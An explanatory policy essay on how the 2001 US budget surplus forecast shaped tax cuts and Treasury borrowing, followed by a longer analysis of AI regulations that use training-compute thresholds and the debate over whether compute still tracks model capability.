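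Congress passed a law in December 2000 to replace the reference rate used in certain programmes, according to GAO's *Federal Debt* (2001), and the Treasury held its last auction of the one-year bill two months later.

The Federal Reserve (Fed), the American central bank, had a different worry, because it was adding to its holdings of Treasury securities every year as the economy grew, while the Treasury was reducing the total outstanding. The Fed owned 17 percent of marketable Treasuries in August 2000. Fleming calculated that the Fed's share would reach 25 percent in 2002, 50 percent in 2005 and nearly 100 percent in 2007.

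Fleming still thought the Fed would be able to conduct monetary policy. It already made many of its adjustments through short-term loans, which it had expanded to $141 billion to meet the demand for cash at the turn of the millennium. It could accept other securities as collateral for these loans, or buy some outright. But if it bought one company's bonds and not another's, people would suspect it of favouritism.

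Markets were also finding substitutes for Treasuries. Schwartz (2001) reported that Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, expected private markets to create new benchmarks. Fannie Mae, a government-chartered mortgage company, had started selling large, regular bond issues modelled on the Treasury's, and some traders were pricing other bonds against them. Fleming warned that these bonds carried some risk of default. They never fully replaced Treasuries, which was fortunate, because in September 2008 the government had to take control of Fannie Mae to keep it from collapsing.

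### From a surplus to a tax cut

President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 wanting to cut taxes by $1.6 trillion over ten years. Five days later Greenspan gave him an unexpected argument for doing so. Greenspan (2001), in *Outlook for the federal budget and implications for fiscal policy*, put it to the Senate, and on 2 March he gave the House a fuller version in *Current fiscal issues* (2001). It went roughly like this:

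1. Productivity has grown much faster since 1995 and the improvement looks lasting, so large surpluses will probably continue.
2. With these surpluses, the government can pay off its debt before the end of the decade.
3. If the surpluses continue after that, the government will have to buy private assets, such as company shares. This could begin within five to seven years.
4. Politicians would eventually influence what the government bought, so capital would go to less productive uses and living standards would suffer.
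5. The surplus should therefore shrink to almost nothing by the time the debt is gone. It should shrink gradually, because a sudden large tax cut might come when the economy did not need stimulus.
6. Tax cuts are a better way to shrink it than new spending, because spending programmes often grow far beyond their original plans.

Each step follows fairly well from the one before, but the conclusion depends on the first two, which are forecasts. Greenspan acknowledged the uncertainty, telling senators that the risk of falling back into deficit was "not negligible" and that economists did not fully understand why income tax receipts had been so strong. Yet he also said that in almost any credible scenario, short of a major and prolonged contraction, the country would get the full benefits of debt reduction before the end of the decade. That is hard to reconcile with CBO's pessimistic case, which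 did not require a long contraction.

Greenspan also gave too little weight to the fact that cutting taxes too early would be a worse mistake than cutting them too late. If Congress waited and the surpluses arrived, it could cut taxes in 2004 with a much smaller debt. If it cut taxes immediately and the surpluses did not arrive, it would have to raise taxes again or borrow. A sudden adjustment could be awkward, as Greenspan said, but the government still owed $3.4 trillion, so Congress had several years to start a gradual one.

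### Whether the government could own shares safely

Peter Orszag, an economist who later ran CBO, replied in February in *"The Peril of Zero Debt" and the Long-Term Budgetary Outlook* (Orszag 2001), written for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. In this paper he did not dispute the size of the surpluses, though he stressed that they would be temporary because the population was ageing. He disputed the fourth step, arguing that even if government ownership of shares did some harm, giving up the surplus to avoid it could do more.

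When the government saves a surplus, more money is available for investment, and the economy later produces more. Orszag compared saving only the Social Security surplus with a plan that also saved the Medicare surplus and a third of the remaining surplus. Under the second plan, the country would have $800 billion more capital by the end of 2011 and would produce about $70 billion more, or half a percent of output, in 2012. Anyone who preferred the first plan to keep the government out of the stock market would have to believe that the government's investments would waste at least $70 billion a year.

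Orszag thought that very unlikely. State and local pension funds already owned $2.8 trillion of private assets, including almost $2 trillion in shares, without obvious damage to the economy. They put at most 2.5 percent of their money into investments that might reflect political preferences. Denmark had a public pension fund worth a quarter of its national output. An American fund could have an independent board and hold only index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list, so officials would not choose the companies.

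Greenspan answered some of this in his March testimony. He said index funds can buy only publicly traded companies, which account for perhaps three-fifths of private capital, so smaller firms might find it harder to raise money. He also accepted that a federal retirement plan for government employees had stayed free of politics, but thought this was because members were watching their own accounts. People with a guaranteed pension have less reason to watch. That is a fair point about incentives, but most state pension funds also promise fixed benefits, and according to Orszag's evidence they had behaved reasonably well.

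The government later bought into private companies, but not because it had a surplus to invest. By July 2026 it had taken shares or claims on future revenue in more than two dozen companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel, according to Axios' *The surprising reason Alan Greenspan backed tax cuts in 2001*.

### The trigger that the Senate rejected

Greenspan had also said that any long-term tax plan should take effect in stages, and that it could include provisions to limit "surplus-reducing actions" if the government missed targets for the surplus and the debt. He thought tax cuts without such provisions would be prudent only if they were very unlikely to push the budget outside Social Security into deficit.

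Evan Bayh, a Democratic senator from Indiana, and several colleagues wrote to Bush on 5 February to ask for such a trigger, in a letter published by Tax Notes (2001). Time reported that eleven moderate senators from both parties had made a trigger the first condition of their support. Bayh's amendment would have delayed tax cuts and increases in mandatory spending, which goes out automatically under existing law, if the government missed certain deficit targets over the next ten years. It would also have limited discretionary spending, which Congress votes on each year, according to the Congressional Record (2001).

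The amendment needed 60 votes because it required senators to waive their budget rules. On 21 May, 49 senators voted for the waiver and 50 against, as ProPublica's *Senate Vote 118* records. Five Republicans supported it and six Democrats opposed it. Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, proposed a milder "mid-course review process" to ensure debt reduction, which was pending the next day, according to the Congressional Record. Two days after the trigger vote, the Senate passed a $1.35 trillion tax cut by 62 to 38, smaller than the $1.6 trillion Bush wanted (PBS, 2001). The act that Bush signed in June contained neither a trigger nor a review.

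A trigger would have helped, but less than its supporters might have hoped. Suppose it had taken effect at the end of 2002, when the budget was already in deficit, and had frozen the tax cut at that year's cost of about $37 billion. The act would then have cost about $370 billion from 2002 to 2011, instead of the $1,275 billion that CBO recorded. That saving of about $900 billion is only 8 percent of the gap between the projected and actual budget balances, although the trigger would also have saved interest. Limits on spending might have saved more, but Congress would probably have exempted the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

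Deficits usually appear in recessions, so the trigger would also have cancelled tax cuts just when most economists would want to keep them. A better version might have waited until the economy had grown for a year or two, or used the level of debt instead of the yearly deficit.

### What happened to the surplus

Officials were slow to recognise the reversal. A Federal Reserve (2001) speech on 11 June, four days after Bush signed the tax cut, still discussed what the government should do once it had no debt. By January 2002 the projected ten-year surplus had fallen from $5.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, and CBO attributed about 60 percent of the fall to new laws. Even then, CBO projected only two years of small deficits, followed by surpluses reaching $641 billion in 2012. The government actually borrowed about $1.1 trillion that year.

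In 2011 CBO published a table comparing its January 2001 budget projection with the actual results since then. It separated the effects of new laws from those of the economy and of errors in estimating taxes and spending. The table below shows selected years, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Projected surplus | Actual surplus or deficit | Change from new laws | Change from the economy and estimating errors |
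|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 313 | −158 | −150 | −321 |
| 2004 | 397 | −413 | −520 | −290 |
| 2006 | 505 | −248 | −633 | −120 |
| 2007 | 573 | −161 | −723 | −11 |
| 2009 | 710 | −1,413 | −1,413 | −710 |
| 2010 | 796 | −1,294 | −1,516 | −574 |

Greenspan had told the House in March 2001 to expect a surplus of about $800 billion in 2010. The result was a deficit of $1.3 trillion. Over the ten years from 2002 to 2011, the budget missed its projection by $11.8 trillion, which CBO's figures divide as follows:

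- $2.8 trillion from tax cuts
- $2.9 trillion from discretionary spending, including the wars
- $1.4 trillion from mandatory spending, including new Medicare coverage for prescription drugs
- $1.4 trillion from interest on the extra debt that these laws caused
- $3.3 trillion from the economy and estimating errors

The tax cut of 2001 accounts for about 11 percent of the total, not counting interest.

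CBO's ten-year table does not separate the effects of the recession from estimating errors. *What If the National Debt Were Eliminated* (Labonte 2002), a Congressional Research Service report, does so for 2002, using the estimates available that February. The economic slowdown had reduced the expected surplus by $148 billion, new laws by $91 billion and estimating errors by $94 billion. For the first time in many years, people were paying less tax than would be expected from the rate of economic growth, which was the weakness Greenspan had warned about.

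The economy alone would not have produced lasting deficits. Without the new laws, the budget would have roughly balanced in 2002, 2003 and 2009 and been in surplus in the other seven years, for a ten-year surplus of about $2.3 trillion. The forecast's economic assumptions were wrong by a large amount, but its assumption that Congress would leave the laws alone was further off. The forecast helped to undermine that assumption, because a projected surplus of $5.6 trillion encouraged Congress to cut taxes and spend more.

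CBO calls the table a very rough guide. It records each law at the cost CBO estimated when Congress passed it, so the bank rescue of 2008 appears at $189 billion, although CBO later put the cost at $19 billion and counted the correction among the estimating changes. Some of the laws were also responses to the attacks of September 2001 or to the financial crisis, so they were hardly a way of using up a surplus.

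The debt rose accordingly, from 36 percent of national output at the end of 2007 to an expected 73 percent in September 2012, the highest level since 1950, according to CBO (2012). In 2026 it roughly equals a year's output. Axios put recent deficits at around $2 trillion a year, even with full employment.

### Why the tax cuts had an expiry date

The 2001 tax act had a sunset clause that ended all of its provisions by 31 December 2010. Congress included the clause because of the Senate's rules, not to check whether the surpluses had arrived.

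Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which means delaying a bill by refusing to end debate. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a majority. But any senator can object if such a bill would increase the deficit after the period covered by Congress's budget plan, and overriding the objection takes 60 votes. The 2001 plan ran to September 2011, and the final version of the act received only 58 votes. Its sponsors avoided the objection by having the tax cuts expire within that period. This also made the act look cheaper, because the official ten-year cost left out most of the final year.

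One odd result was that the tax on large inheritances fell in stages, disappeared for people who died in 2010, and was due to return in full in 2011. Gramm, who wanted to abolish it permanently, complained in June 2002 of "a quirk in the rules of the Senate" (Congressional Record (2002)).

When the tax cuts were about to expire, the surplus was long gone, but the country was recovering slowly from a deep recession. In December 2010 Congress extended them for two years. In January 2013 it made most of them permanent, which CBO estimated would cost nearly $4 trillion over ten years compared with letting them end. By then the government had run deficits of more than $1 trillion for four years in a row.

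The country no longer needed a tax cut to avoid paying off its debt, so supporters argued instead that a sudden tax increase would hurt families and might cause another recession. That was a reasonable concern, but it better justified delaying the increase than making the tax cuts permanent. Congress also made the ban on internet taxes permanent for a different reason from the original one.

The sunset clause still made some difference. In 2013 Congress let the top rate rise from 35 percent to 39.6 percent for individuals with taxable incomes above $400,000 and couples above $450,000. If the cuts had been permanent, supporters of this increase would have had to get it through a House of Representatives whose majority opposed it. Because the cuts were due to end, supporters could refuse a full extension and wait for them to expire.

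### The thirty-year bond

The Treasury also acted on the forecast, but its decision was easier to undo. It reduced its auctions of thirty-year bonds from three a year to two, and then in 2000 bought back about $30 billion of long-term bonds before they were due, according to GAO. On 31 October 2001 it stopped selling thirty-year bonds because it did not expect to need them. The budget year that began that month ended in a deficit of $158 billion.

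In August 2005 the Treasury announced that the thirty-year bond would return, and it held the first new auction in February 2006. The one-year bill came back in 2008. The main remaining effect of the suspension is that no thirty-year bonds fall due between February 2031 and February 2036.

This was easy partly because Treasury officials did not need a vote in Congress to change which bonds they sold. They could hardly miss the change in the budget, since they had to borrow more every month to cover it. Pension funds and insurers wanted long-term bonds to match the payments they had promised. No large group depended on the suspension, whereas tens of millions of households had come to rely on the lower tax rates.

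## How AI rules came to use training compute, 2022 to 2025

In October 2023 the American government again tied a rule to a count of arithmetic operations, this time the training compute of a single AI model. The rule applied above 10^26 operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, one tenth as high. These totals are easy to confuse with the speeds used in the old supercomputer limits. In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly gave both AI thresholds in operations per second.

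### Why regulators expected compute to matter

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls by about a tenth for each tenfold increase in training compute. Such regularities, called scaling laws, let a developer estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it.

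Scaling laws do not predict which skills a larger model will have. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described skills, such as adding three-digit numbers, that were missing from small models and appeared in larger ones. Other researchers thought the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that partial credit would show steady improvement. Markus Anderljung and colleagues answered in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a driverless car crashes. If the next tenfold increase in training compute could bring a dangerous skill nobody had predicted, governments had a reason to watch the largest training runs.

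They also expected those runs to keep growing. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could be using about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The cost of the largest runs was doubling roughly every ten months, so only a few rich companies would be able to afford them.

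Scharre did not expect those companies to keep any particular ability to themselves for long, because chips were getting cheaper and training methods more efficient. He forecast that a 10^26 FLOP model would cost about $155 million to train in 2024, and that matching its performance would cost around $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028. This implied that a fixed compute threshold would correspond to different capabilities over time.

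### How to estimate training compute

A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards to find how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so a common estimate is:

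training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, would need about 3,900 years at full speed to do that much arithmetic, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

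| Model | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Share of EU line (10^25) | Share of American line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% | 0.3% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | 210% | 21% |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

The formula is less clear for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, lists Trinity Large, a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU line, while counting all of them gives 4.1 × 10^25, well above it. The lower figure is closer to the amount of arithmetic the computers did.

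Regulators also have to decide which computation counts as training. After the main run, called pre-training, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and improve particular skills. The EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024 counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and many companies may fine-tune the same model.

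### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only as an example. The American government adopted it three months later. They wanted to identify models that might be dangerous before anyone trained them, and admitted that no rigorous method existed. A training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone, so its developer could presumably afford to comply with regulation. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any existing general-purpose model was dangerous enough to need the rules they had in mind.

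President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers training or planning to train a model above it had to tell the government about the training, how they were protecting the model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The order targeted the next generation of models. The threshold was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, and no developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. Scharre explained that the number reflected a lack of information about larger models, not a known hazard.

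The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as protein sequences. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already used about six times that much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Unlike the American order, the act was meant to cover existing leading models as well as future ones. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler listed one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported exceeding the threshold, and others that had probably exceeded it, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

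The act justifies its use of compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time, but does not explain why the threshold is 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of that size cost only about $7 million. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run but that many had spent more than $10 million.

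California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, said these thresholds were a clear way to exclude models that tests had already shown could not cause critical harm. The bill was therefore also meant to cover future models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

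Lawmakers kept using the 10^26 threshold after the order and the bill were gone. California used it again in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York used it in the RAISE Act that December. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as having become a standard for extra scrutiny, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes that training compute is the most common way for laws to define frontier models. A few large companies had probably trained models above the threshold by the time the two states acted, so the laws were meant to cover existing models as well as later ones.

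### Five premises

These rules depend on five premises, which no single law sets out together:

1. Compute predicts capability. Models that take more compute to train can generally do more.
2. Capability predicts danger. More capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they fail.
3. Training is where capability is made. Developers cannot add nearly as much afterwards, for example by giving a finished model tools or more inference compute.
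4. Few developers cross the line. Regulators can therefore deal with each one, and each one can afford to comply.
5. Large runs can be seen in advance. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start, and outsiders such as cloud companies can notice.

Legislators were most open about the first two. The EU act says that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities and that compute approximates capability. The others are closer to the implicit assumptions that Dewar's team found in the Army's plans, though Anderljung and colleagues questioned the fourth in print. They wrote that if millions of people could train highly capable models, governments might need to focus on how people use them and on defending against misuse.

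Even supporters of thresholds expected more developers to cross a fixed line each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator can respond by raising the threshold, but that won't help if training compute stops predicting capability, or if developers start to create much of that capability after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that recent events had already undermined the belief that larger pre-training runs were the main source of progress.

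The American order required developers to report large training runs, and it also required reports on computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the United States nor the EU set up an independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report.

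### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, called training compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because compute is related to loss, loss to capability and capability to risk, and none of these relationships is exact. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and compute were related to risk only through these steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

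Supporters of compute thresholds defended them because better measures come too late. A developer can test a model for dangerous skills only once the model exists, but a thief could steal it during training. Compute is easy to calculate and can be estimated from the training plans. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or designs. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model.

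Heim and Koessler therefore wanted governments to use compute to identify which developers must report to them and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a developer needs, and a developer whose model proved harmless could drop precautions. They compared this with the EU's rules for online platforms, under which having 45 million monthly users triggers a risk assessment. They thought the American order and the EU act mostly used compute this way.

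They were less sure whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Falling costs are a reason to raise it, because smaller companies will start to cross it. Regulators should also raise it if models above it turn out to be safe. Officials in charge of the supercomputer limits had an easier task, because faster computers were always a reason to raise those limits.

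### The case against it

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Scaling laws predict loss, but regulators need to know when particular dangers will appear, and researchers had a poor record of predicting that.

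Hooker's main evidence was the progress of small models. On one public leaderboard, the best average score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Some small models easily beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon 180B.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than twice as much compute as GPT-3 used, though GPT-3 has over twenty times as many parameters. But Falcon 180B used about five times as much compute as the small Llama 3, so better methods and data explain part of the progress. These comparisons are also between models of different ages, so they show that a given amount of compute produces a more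 capable model each year, which would make the threshold out of date, but not that compute has stopped mattering among models of the same year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a similar defence, arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Hooker's argument about improvements after training is stronger. Both papers cite research finding that techniques such as giving a model tools, or having it reason step by step, can improve it as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. On that estimate, Llama 3 405B, whose official training compute is 38 percent of the American threshold, could perform like a model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 to 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Heim and Koessler replied that developers would improve the larger models too, so the ranking would stay much the same.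 They suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a margin of safety. Their argument about ranking works if the aim is to find the most capable models of the moment, as in the EU, but less well if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because a model can reach that level without being among the most capable.

A threshold may also change what developers do. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that it gives them one more reason to use less compute. Heim and Koessler regarded more efficient methods as ordinary progress, not evasion, but either way the threshold doesn't alert the regulator to a model trained with less compute than it specifies.

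Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a relative one. Each year regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked on an index of several measures rather than compute alone, including tests for the dangers that concerned them. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty as having less than 60 percent of the median income, so the line moves as incomes rise. A relative threshold would move as models changed, like the proposal to license only computers fast enough for the Top500 list. But a model's rank would depend on what competitors released and on tests of the finished model. Developers could not tell before training whether a model would be in the top 10 percent, so regulators would lose the early warning that Heim and Koessler valued most.

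Both papers said that compute should not be the only measure and that governments would have to revise their thresholds, but they disagreed about how much time governments had to do so. Hooker thought the relationship between compute and risk was already changing rapidly. Heim and Koessler accepted that it might weaken, or even disappear if pre-training became less important, but they expected any change to be gradual.

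## Whether training compute still tracks capability

The most capable models each year still come from a few companies with enormous amounts of computing power. But a developer now needs much less training compute to match GPT-4 than OpenAI used to build it, and companies have learned to make models much more capable after pre-training. Most of the five premises behind compute thresholds have held or drifted in 2025 and 2026, but the premise that capability comes from training reversed for a time, at least for rules that count only pre-training.

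### How fast the necessary compute falls

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

The low estimate comes from more than 200 evaluations of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. Researchers fitted scaling laws to the results and calculated how much compute a model from each year needed to predict equally well. That amount halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

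The high estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, the analyst listed the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, then measured how quickly the minimum compute fell. The rate ranged from a factor of 2 a year to about 30,000, depending on the level. The average, weighted by the analyst's judgement, was 57, rounded up to 60. The median was 16. The analyst forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

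The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The low one covers only pre-training and how well a model predicts text. The high one covers everything developers did to raise test scores, including fine-tuning and training on the output of better models. Some of those gains may be illusory, since the test questions are more likely to be in newer models' training data. Newer models also often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Leaving out Llama 3 405B and one other model lowered the average only from 57 to 44, although critics had suspected that wasteful early models such as Llama 3 405B inflated the result.

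Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used a more controlled method. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 over six years, or only 1.9 per year. But their largest models used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and some improvements may help only in much larger models.

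The next table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP.

| Years later | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 16 times a year | Falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

After three years at the low rate, a thousand Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed could train the model in two weeks. At the high rate, a single chip could do it in less than two days. The high rate is hard to believe over three years because it rests on two years of data and includes one-off gains such as the move to reasoning models. Even the low rate would put the model's training compute far below both the EU and American thresholds.

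Comparisons of individual models support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capability index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Llama 3 405B, trained with almost four times the compute set by the EU threshold, scores 129. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scores 145, although it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. To reach the EU threshold in pre-training, it would have needed some 560 trillion tokens, about 36 times as many as Llama was trained on.

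These changes are drift rather than reversal, because Heim and Koessler, Scharre and others expected training to become more efficient. Even at the low rate of efficiency gains, the EU would have had to cut its threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years to keep covering models as capable as those it covered at first. That is close to the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and would bring in many developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier.

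### More ability from the same model

A trained model produces one token at a time, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it does more arithmetic on the problem and can build on its earlier steps. It can also attempt the problem many times, and a person or program then picks the best or most common answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes an often observed pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points.

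Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5 percent of attempts. It then has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 92 percent chance in fifty. Repeated attempts are only useful if somebody can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that can be checked with tests but much harder for a legal opinion.

Users can also run many copies of a model as agents that use tools, keep notes and divide a job among themselves. Buyers once linked ordinary computers in a similar way to get round the supercomputer limits. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A developer with 100,000 chips could therefore run 12,500 copies of a model that needs eight. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they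 run on cheap models.

The measured gains from reasoning are large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, scored 41 on the ten-benchmark index without extended reasoning and 50 with it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, less than a month later. R1 scored almost 7 points higher than V3 on Epoch AI's index. The best scores of models without reasoning had been rising by about 6 points a year, while those of reasoning models have risen by about 14 points a year.

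Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress. Three sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, did not. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. The three that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, so progress may be slower where answers are harder to check.

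Some of these gains come from training rather than inference. Developers teach models to reason well through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises on problems and whatever led to good answers is strengthened. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against attributing most of the recent progress to ever larger spending on inference. A rule that counts all training compute, as the EU's does, would include reinforcement learning, but a rule that counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, would miss it.

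### Who pays for inference, and who regulates it

Extra inference reduces the training a model needs but costs money every time someone uses the model. A thousand-token answer from Llama 3 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. A hundred attempts of 50,000 tokens each take about 4 × 10^18, or 5,000 times as many. A company with millions of customers could not afford that for every question, but somebody who needed just one dangerous answer could easily afford it, because it is only about a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model.

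Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model, which anyone can download, worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. The premise that more capable models can do more harm has held, and this test supports it. The test also shows that a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

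Governments have so far regulated training runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory approach, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a hundredfold reduction would move a model from the American threshold to a tenth of the EU threshold.

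Ansari also calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Ansari is right that it doesn't determine capability, but the laws only need it to be a fair indication. A duty on inference would also be difficult to design. A large training run has one identifiable customer for weeks or months, while inference reaches a cloud company as huge numbers of small requests, and inspecting them would intrude on its users' privacy. Ansari found commercial technology for 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, but judged none of the 20 adequate against a government that ran models itself and wanted to hide that it was doing so.

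### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. For example, the large model might write solutions to a million mathematics problems, which the small one would learn to predict token by token. These outputs are cleaner and more relevant than text from the internet, so the small model needs less compute to reach a given ability.

Training compute thresholds are hard to apply when a developer trains one model on another's output. Suppose a developer has Llama 3 405B write one trillion tokens and trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them.

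| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Writing the training text | 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion | 8.1 × 10^23 |
| Total for the small model | | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Training Llama in the first place | | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The EU's rule counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, which raises the small model's total about eighteenfold. The total is still less than 9 percent of the threshold. Adding the compute used to train Llama itself would put the small model above the threshold, along with every other model trained on Llama's output, however weak.

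Distillation requires someone to train a large model first, so a compute threshold can still cover the first model with a given ability. It is less likely to cover the distilled copies that follow, which take less compute to train, and their developers may have none of the safeguards that the first developer had to adopt.

### How many developers there are

Outsiders can't easily check the 2025 forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, because several leading developers publish too little to estimate their training compute. Epoch AI's capability scores provide a rough check on the number of developers instead. At the end of 2023, only OpenAI had a model that scored at least as high as the original GPT-4. Nine developers did by the end of 2024, and at least fourteen did by early August 2026. Ten of them had also reached the score of GPT-5, which was then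 less than a year old.

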